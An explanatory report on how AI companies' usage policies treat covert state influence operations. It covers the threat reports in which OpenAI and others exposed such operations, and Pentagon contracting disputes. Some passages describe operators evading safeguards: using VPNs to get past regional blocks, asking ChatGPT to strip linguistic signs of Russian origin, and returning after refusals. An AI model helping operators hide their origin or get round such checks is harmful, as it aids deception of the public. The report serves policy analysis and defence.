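# AI companies' usage policies and threat reports on state influence operations

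## What a covert influence operation is, and what the companies forbid

A usage policy is the rules a customer accepts when using a company's AI models. A customer who breaks them can lose access. OpenAI has a policy for ChatGPT and its other products, Anthropic for Claude, Google for its generative AI products, and Microsoft for the AI services it sells to businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has one for its Llama models and separate rules for its social networks. The policies cover subjects from weapons to fake reviews, and all of them restrict deception. Since 2024, AI companies have also published reports on state operators caught using their models to sway opinion under false names. The same companies sell AI to governments, including the US military, so it matters exactly what the rules forbid and to whom they apply.

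### How companies enforce a usage policy

Developers enforce their policies partly before anyone uses a model, by training it to refuse some requests. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the model's training. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers often say they do this to make outputs that would break the policy less likely. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 2 to reduce the risk of crime, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified professional advice, and the Llama 2 licence forbids the same things.

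Refusals do little against influence operations because the requests are so ordinary. Most people who ask for a short comment agreeing with a blog post have no bad purpose. The request breaks the rules when the user posts the comment under an invented name on behalf of a government, but the request may give no sign of this.

Companies therefore monitor accounts as well. OpenAI made developers register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to "a combination of automated and manual methods" of monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of software and human reviewers. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict repeat offenders' Google accounts and hears appeals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user, slow or limit the service,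 or suspend or end access. The policy adds that a blocked output does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. Microsoft may withdraw a service at its "sole discretion" under its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. People can download Meta's Llama model and run it on their own machines, in which case Meta has no account to monitor or close.

### False content, hidden sources and open messaging

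OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who do not reveal their "true identity or intentions". The company's definition in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) was almost the same, but did not include the word "deceptive".

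Under this definition, the content of a covert influence operation can be true. The operation misleads readers about who is speaking to them, through a false or hidden source. False content is a separate problem, and plenty of it comes from people writing sincerely under their own names. Open government messaging, which an embassy or ministry publishes under its own name, may also be slanted or even untrue, but readers know whose view they are getting and can discount it. A covert operation denies them that chance by concealing the source.

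Covert influence operations typically use fake personas, invented people with names, pictures and histories who are presented online as real. Impersonation differs because it uses the identity of someone who exists. Several of the companies' rules mention only impersonation.

Meta calls organised activity of this kind coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. Under Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, activity meets the definition if "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Meta calls it foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from their target audience. An earlier definition, preserved in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* page for US readers, also required that operators "primarily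 seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since dropped that condition, so a network of false identities can now qualify whatever its subject.

In the same policy, Meta forbids governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media from using their official departments and embassies to deny an attack on another state's territory. These departments and embassies do not hide their identity, so this is a rule on content, though it appears among rules on false identity.

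### The current rules side by side

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to a copy captured in October by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* in December 2024, and Microsoft's wording below comes from version 2.0 of its code, dated April 2025. Meta kept the deception clause from its Llama 3 policy in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

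| Rules | Deception in general | False identity | Hidden source or sponsor | Politics and elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use to "manipulate or deceive people" | "impersonation"; a real person's likeness without consent | No separate clause | "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" |
| Anthropic | No "deceptive or misleading information" about people, groups or events | "fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" | No use to "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" | No false or misleading political information; no fake statements from candidates |
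| Google | No "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities" | "Impersonating an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive | No claim that a human alone made the content, in order to deceive | No misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" |
| Microsoft | No intentionally deceptive content likely to harm the public interest | "fake accounts, automated inauthentic activity" | No claim to speak for a company or government body without its permission | No deceptive content on election integrity; no simulated politicians, "even with their consent" |
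| Meta, for Llama 4 | No use to "intentionally deceive or mislead others" | Impersonation "without consent, authorization, or legal right" | No presenting of outputs as human-generated | Nothing specific in the deception clause |
| Meta, for its social networks | No inauthentic accounts or pages used to deceive Meta or its users | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | No inauthentic accounts that mislead about the "origin" of the entity behind them | Foreign interference, whatever the topic |

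OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in how specific their rules are. OpenAI has no clause that names fake personas. It relies on its general ban on manipulating or deceiving people, which is broad enough to cover them but leaves the company to judge each case. Its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* rules out "fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments" and other astroturfing (organised activity made to look like spontaneous public support). But the article defines political campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. A hundred fake citizens praising a foreign army would mostly fall outside that definition, so the general ban would have to cover them.

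The techniques Anthropic bans include, besides personas and hidden sponsorship, sockpuppets (accounts whose operator pretends to be someone else), networks of seemingly independent outlets that hide a common source, and planting material of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will draw on it. Customers also may not build tools for "sockpuppet account creation" or "coordinated inauthentic behavior", or sell them as a service, so a contractor that wrote persona software would be in breach even if it never posted anything itself.

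Anthropic's list used to be shorter. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) covered fake personas in one clause, which barred using them to mislead others about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". A government agency acting under a statute could have argued that it had a legal right. Anthropic has since removed those words. Meta still has similar wording in its policy for Llama, but it applies only to impersonating another individual.

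### How OpenAI's wording changed, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's first rules on the subject covered the products developers could build. The earliest entry in its changelog, from February 2021, clarified that these could not include generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Its November 2021 content guidelines defined deception as "content that is false or misleading", gave fraud and disinformation as examples, and separately listed any content meant to influence the political process.

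OpenAI had influence operations in mind from the start, perhaps too much so. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it thought propagandists would want long articles. The caps had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk.

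OpenAI's *Usage policies* (February 2023) merged the company's rules on content with its rules on products. The policies banned "fraudulent or deceptive activity" and political campaigning or lobbying, and required chatbots to disclose that they were AI. OpenAI updated the rules on campaigning again in March, but The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would still readily produce the political messaging the company had forbidden, as Engadget reported.

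OpenAI next rewrote its usage policies in January 2024, when it also removed the ban on military use. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, describes how OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into three lists and added examples to the older restrictions. OpenAI said in its changelog that it aimed to provide clearer rules and more guidance for each service. In July 2025, its guidance for its web-browsing agent, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), also forbade users to conceal the role of AI in an interaction.

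In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products. These *Usage policies* (2025) ban manipulating or deceiving people and list "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" as one item under that ban. They do not name disinformation, which the 2021 guidelines gave as an example, or include the 2023 rule that chatbots must identify themselves. The latest revision kept this wording; the company's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists four changes, none of them about deception.

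Over five years, OpenAI moved from describing forbidden content to describing forbidden conduct. An accurate article with a concealed sponsor is hard to classify as "content that is false or misleading", but publishing it can be a way to deceive people. However, the newer wording is so general that customers can learn little from it about which practices OpenAI has in mind.

### Four hard examples

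A government might run a news site that hides its state sponsor and prints only true articles. Anthropic's ban on concealed sponsorship covers this exactly. OpenAI would have to use its general clause, and a recent case suggests that it would. Its August 2026 report describes a Russian campaign that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, many of them genuine scholarship. One, about migration governance, came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI's models did not write the articles. The company banned accounts that had written social media posts promoting the site and had told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. This case differs from the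 example because the bylines were false and OpenAI did not identify the Russian state as the sponsor. Google's rules fit the example worst. The items they list concern fraud, impersonation, false expertise, misleading claims and pretended human authorship, so Google would have to stretch "other deceptive actions" to cover a truthful site with a secret owner.

A government chatbot that discloses its sponsor and the fact that it is an AI is not a covert influence operation. It meets the disclosure rules of Anthropic and Microsoft, though it could still break their content rules if it stated falsehoods. OpenAI also restricts some open persuasion. A chatbot that urged voters to back a party would break its campaigning rule even if it disclosed both facts, and one that pressed foreign legislators to lift sanctions might count as lobbying. Anthropic used to be even stricter. In 2024 it barred users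 from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", which would have ruled out most government advocacy. The political section of its current policy has no such ban and mainly covers deception and disruption.

An intelligence officer who invents a profile to join an online group, and then only reads, is not trying to influence anyone, so this is not an influence operation by OpenAI's definition. The profile is still a fake persona, and Anthropic forbids creating one to mislead people about its origin, whatever the further aim. Microsoft bans fake accounts outright. Impersonation clauses do not apply because the profile does not copy a real person. OpenAI's and Google's privacy rules are a more direct obstacle. OpenAI bars attempts to monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation and requires its approval for intelligence uses. Google forbids tracking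 or monitoring people without their consent. On Facebook, the profile would break the ban on deceiving users about identity, though Meta wrote that policy about networks and it fits a single silent account poorly.

The last example is a real journalist whom a state pays in secret. Because the journalist's identity is genuine, the case falls outside Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which depends on false identities, and outside Microsoft's ban on fake accounts. It fits OpenAI's definition of covert influence because the actor behind the articles stays hidden, but the only part of OpenAI's policy that applies is its general language about deceiving people. Only Anthropic forbids the central act, concealing who paid for material intended to influence the public. If a model wrote the column and the journalist claimed it as unaided work, Google's and Llama's rules against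 passing off AI text as human would also apply, as they would if no state were involved.

### Whether the rules exempt any country

None of the six sets of rules makes an exception for a named country. Meta's enforcement is "agnostic of content or ideology" and the same worldwide. It defines foreign interference by where the operators are relative to their audience, so the 
definition covers American officials running fake Iranian accounts as well as Iranian officials running fake American ones. Meta's change log shows that the policy once had a separate ban on "Government Interference", meaning operations attributable to a government. That clause has been removed, but the general ban still covers state operators. OpenAI prohibits election interference "foreign or domestic".

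Nationality does matter for access. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the operators behind the Burke Institute posts used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and Anthropic bans giving people access in breach of its list of supported regions. The companies can also make exceptions. Google may waive its rules where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic can agree separate terms with a government customer, and so can Meta, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

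## How threat reports are made and what they have found

A threat report is a company's public account of misuse it found on its services and how it responded. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic also publish findings, but OpenAI's reports describe its investigations in enough detail for readers to follow each step.

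### From a first signal to a published report

The first lead often comes from another company. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a Russian account that wrote about African politics. In August 2024, a report Microsoft had just published on an Iranian group helped OpenAI find the group's accounts.

Investigators then look for related accounts by comparing the language of the prompts, the hours of use and the way users connect. One group of ChatGPT users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy and drafted emails to American officials, but they typed in the simplified characters used in mainland China and worked mainland business hours. Location is a weaker guide. A network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, had users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. OpenAI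 grouped them because some wrote comments on articles that others had produced, and because they shared instructions for running the fake accounts.

The next step is to find out where the model's output went. Outsiders struggle with this. Naushad UzZaman, of the security firm Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that there was no reliable way to detect AI-written text. OpenAI can search the web for sentences its own model produced, so it does not have to guess from the style. In the Rudnev case it found an article almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but without the em-dashes. Someone also removed the em-dashes from an article on a Ghanaian news site, leaving a garbled sentence.

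Matches like these lead investigators to social media accounts, which provide more clues. Facebook shows where the managers of some pages are located. One page claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it from someone else.

Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, gets harder as it gets more specific. OpenAI can often name a country with some confidence, but it rarely names an institution. In the Burke Institute case, it judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". One article on the institute's website called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, so the text was probably machine-translated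 from a Slavic language. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Outsiders can check clues like these, but the link between a ChatGPT account and the person using it rests on OpenAI's private records, so readers have to take the company's word for it.

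OpenAI then bans the accounts and may share what it knows. Meta removed the Facebook pages in the African case, and OpenAI gave the authorities information about both operations in its October 2026 report. Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

The last step is publication, and companies choose what to publish. Anthropic described its cases as the "most notable and novel" it had found, rather than as typical misuse, so the number of published cases is weak evidence of how common such operations are.

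### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI usually ends a case with a rating on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator.

| Category | How far the operation spread | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Two China-linked clusters, June 2026 |
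| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without breaking out | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end); Russia's Rybar network (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content | Rudnev network and African articles (both low end); Iranian articles, October 2026 |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian front research centre, October 2026 |
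| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | None of the cases described here |

The scale rates an operation by where its content spreads, not by how many people see it or whether it persuades them. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI kept the network in Category 3 because it had not seen any mainstream outlet pick up the content. The Rudnev network's Facebook pages typically had only a few hundred followers, but the network reached Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles.

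Ratings can also rest on thin evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian network in Category 3, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". OpenAI revisited the rating in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), after the network returned. The network's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and OpenAI saw no sign that any news outlet had cited its videos.

### The first five operations, May 2024

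OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered five: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by Stoic, a private Israeli firm. OpenAI rated none of them above Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an operation's impact from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).

Stoic's operation was the only one run by a company rather than a state. The firm used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent personas and biographies for its fake accounts, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Some of its activity concerned elections in India. Meta banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

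All five operations mixed AI-generated material with material from other sources. Nimmo said at the time that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, which was getting anyone to see it.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user had asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, complaints emailed to Japanese politicians by people posing as foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies, and an effort to redirect public anger towards American tariffs.

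ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user came back with a status report to polish, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead. The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, next to memes that matched the plan's themes. OpenAI's models did not appear to have made the memes. The most popular one on Pixiv had only 108 views, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the operation.

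ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign went ahead anyway. OpenAI only learned this because the user later asked ChatGPT for help with the paperwork.

That paperwork described a much bigger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". It listed more than 100 tactics against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and according to it, 300 operators worked in a single province. OpenAI could match some of the claims to public evidence. For example, the user wrote that colleagues had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm other claims, including one that operators had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

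One update from officials to their superiors recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Officials have reason to exaggerate their success, so they are unlikely to have invented such a poor result.

### Campaigns about AI and OpenAI

The two clusters in OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), did no better. Staff at a private Chinese technology company, probably working for provincial governments, ran one cluster. They posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills and linked to real news stories about power prices. They also asked the model for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, but it refused to write them.

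The other cluster attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, on the grounds that it stayed on one platform and got little or no engagement. But OpenAI also wrote in the same report that the data-centre posts appeared on several platforms, which would fit Category 2 better. The posts it reproduced were from X.

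This report warrants more caution than most because OpenAI has a large stake in data centres and was a target. A set of X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked, which OpenAI called "entirely false". OpenAI tied these accounts to the tariff cluster because they reposted the cluster's material and once quoted the same tweet within hours. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI made this link without the matching text it usually relies on.

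PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) described the campaign's effect in its headline as "basically nothing". OpenAI did not claim otherwise, but argued that the campaign mattered because it indicated which messages Chinese operators were testing. It told CyberScoop that the operators had opportunistically joined an existing debate, which is a fair reading. Most people who complain about data centres have electricity bills to pay, and the campaign is no reason to treat their complaints as Chinese propaganda.

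### Stories in real news outlets

Operations that got their material into news outlets did better. The Russian account in the African case wrote articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no trace of Godsin in Norwegian research records. His photo matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. African news sites carried the articles, while one of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

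Two larger cases followed in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. In the Russian case, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", the operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that claimed to study the Indian diaspora there (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Its director, "Mia Clark", was invented, but its local employees were real people who wrote most of its research themselves and apparently had no idea that they worked for Russians.

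The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Because these reports dealt with wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the Russians controlled the centre and were not just watching it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* (2026). The operators also had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

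The same month, by their own account, the operators sent schools in Lima an email that seemed to come from the local education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Bot Mutiny reports that the Peruvian and Polish press ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

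OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, its highest rating to date. It found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The press stories and official denials are better evidence because they exist independently of the operators' reports. They show that the fakes spread, but not who made them.

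OpenAI did not name a Russian agency behind the operation. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence business, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. They may have worked for Politology, but a rival or a client might have asked about it just as often.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven fake journalists. It used ChatGPT to improve their long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) traces one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", to an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper.

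Some articles could be published without fooling an editor. Hoskins also appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site, which told the broadcaster NPR that its staff do not review posts in its community section before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British site that published the operation's work, did not answer NPR's questions. It is also uncertain whether the Iranian state was behind the articles. The accounts came from Iran, but OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, which it could not identify.

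The same operators also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, though the articles often drew few reactions.

OpenAI gave two operations low Category 4 ratings in February, which CyberScoop overlooked when it called the October cases the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI sees a pattern across its 30 cases in which operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This partly follows from the scale, which ranks any operation in the mainstream media above any that stays on social networks. The denial in Bolivia is stronger evidence for the pattern, because a government had to respond.

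### What the other companies can see

OpenAI and Anthropic see what operators ask their models for, but not the accounts that post the results. Meta sees the accounts and who manages them, but often cannot tell which model wrote the posts. Google runs both the Gemini models and YouTube, so for some operations it can see both the requests and the accounts. Microsoft's analysts follow state propaganda across the web, and the company can also observe state hackers through its software and cloud services.

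Evidence is strongest when two companies reach the same conclusion from different records, as Meta and OpenAI did with Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. In August 2023, Meta attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. More than two years later, the ChatGPT user in the Takaichi case described a website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage.

Meta also acted early in the Iranian case. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the seven bylines, "Michael Harrison", came to light in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles from the operation kept appearing until October. Meta published its findings every quarter for several years. It was still removing such networks in March, but it is unclear whether the regular reports continue.

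Microsoft reported in April 2024 that Spamouflage had spread a fake recording of the businessman Terry Gou before Taiwan's presidential election that January. It was the first time Microsoft had seen a state use AI content to try to sway a foreign election. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found in January 2025 that Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of influence operations' use of Gemini. They used it for research, translation and inventing personas, and Google concluded that AI let them work faster and produce more but didn't give them new capabilities.

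Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of misuse, including influence operations, with cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company's most unusual published case is from 2025, when a firm that sold influence campaigns used Claude to decide when each of more than 100 fake accounts should comment, like or share. Human operators had previously made these decisions. None of the firm's content went viral.

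### How much difference AI makes

A user in the Rybar network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted six of them. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that the audience mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

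The October operations support the same conclusion. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Invented columnists and front organisations with unwitting staff are old techniques. AI's help with language was important, however. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language of the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. A small team that writes poor English would have found this harder before AI.

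These findings cover only operators who used a service that keeps records, and each company sees only part of their work. The writer of the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Two Chinese operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) also used, or tried to use, another American company's models. Developers have no record of how people use open-weight models, such as Llama, that they download and run themselves. The Chinese police user reported that teams in one province had tried two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and learned of the claim only because the user asked ChatGPT to polish the report.

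## From a ban on military use to approval case by case

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day the company deleted "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. OpenAI kept a ban on using its service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example.

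OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". Felix later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, a US military research agency. The later reason explains the deletion better, because "military and warfare" was already easy to understand, and Felix would not say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. Felix said only that nobody, including the military, could use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

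OpenAI deleted the ban on military use from a rule about physical harm. Its separate rules against deception stayed in force. Before the change, an army unit that asked ChatGPT to write posts under the names of invented foreigners would have broken both the military ban and the rules against deception. Afterwards it would have broken only the rules against deception, but the military could now become a customer.

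It is hard to tell how much the old ban achieved. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. By October 2025 OpenAI's policy instead required permission, forbidding use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The November 2026 policy adds law enforcement to these purposes.

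Other companies also accommodated military use. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US agencies and contractors working on national security, but kept a ban on military, warfare and espionage uses in Llama's public policy. Google dropped a pledge in 2025 not to use AI for surveillance or for technology mainly intended to injure people. Microsoft, already a major defence contractor that resold OpenAI's software, had no comparable ban. In May 2024 it gave US intelligence agencies access to GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet. These changes concerned who could buy AI and whether it could be used to hurt or watch people, and the companies did not mention deception in any of them.

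### The prototype contracts of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. Under these contracts, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting".

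They also agreed that the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced, and that the companies would comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google was to tell the Pentagon about adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques".

Later versions of the contracts added more products, but the government blacked out the descriptions, so the documents do not show whether any of these products were for influencing foreign audiences.

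### "Any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Under such a provision, the law rather than the company's usage policy limits what the military may do with a model. That matters for covert influence because the bans on fake personas and hidden sponsors are mostly company rules. If US law allowed a covert campaign abroad, a supplier that had accepted the provision could not use its own policy to object.

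The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, when the two discussed adding Claude to the military's AI portal, GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

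Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March.

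Anthropic sued, with mixed results. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But the Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

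Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. The district court ruled for Anthropic but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. At the February meeting, Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

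### OpenAI's agreement and the deals that followed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three red lines. The military may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions.

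OpenAI argued that it could hold the Pentagon to these limits. The contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood in February 2026, so, according to the company, later changes to those laws would not loosen the limits. OpenAI did not describe any similar protection against changes to the rules on military propaganda.

On 2 March OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said it had been assured that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. That assurance would do little to prevent covert influence work, because the military's psychological operations units belong mainly to the Army.

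Critics objected that outsiders could not check the deal's terms. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the contract would settle what it meant. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt is reasonable because OpenAI described the exclusion without quoting a clause.

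By May 2026 the Pentagon had wider agreements, and Google and xAI had joined OpenAI in agreeing to put their tools on classified networks. Most military staff use a different service, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon intended it for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and the Pentagon described its version of ChatGPT as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

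### The disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates"

One document from the lawsuit, a version of OpenAI's 2025 contract called P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a separate document indicates OpenAI agreed to this version on 6 February 2026.

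OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the clause. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, but OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract did not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

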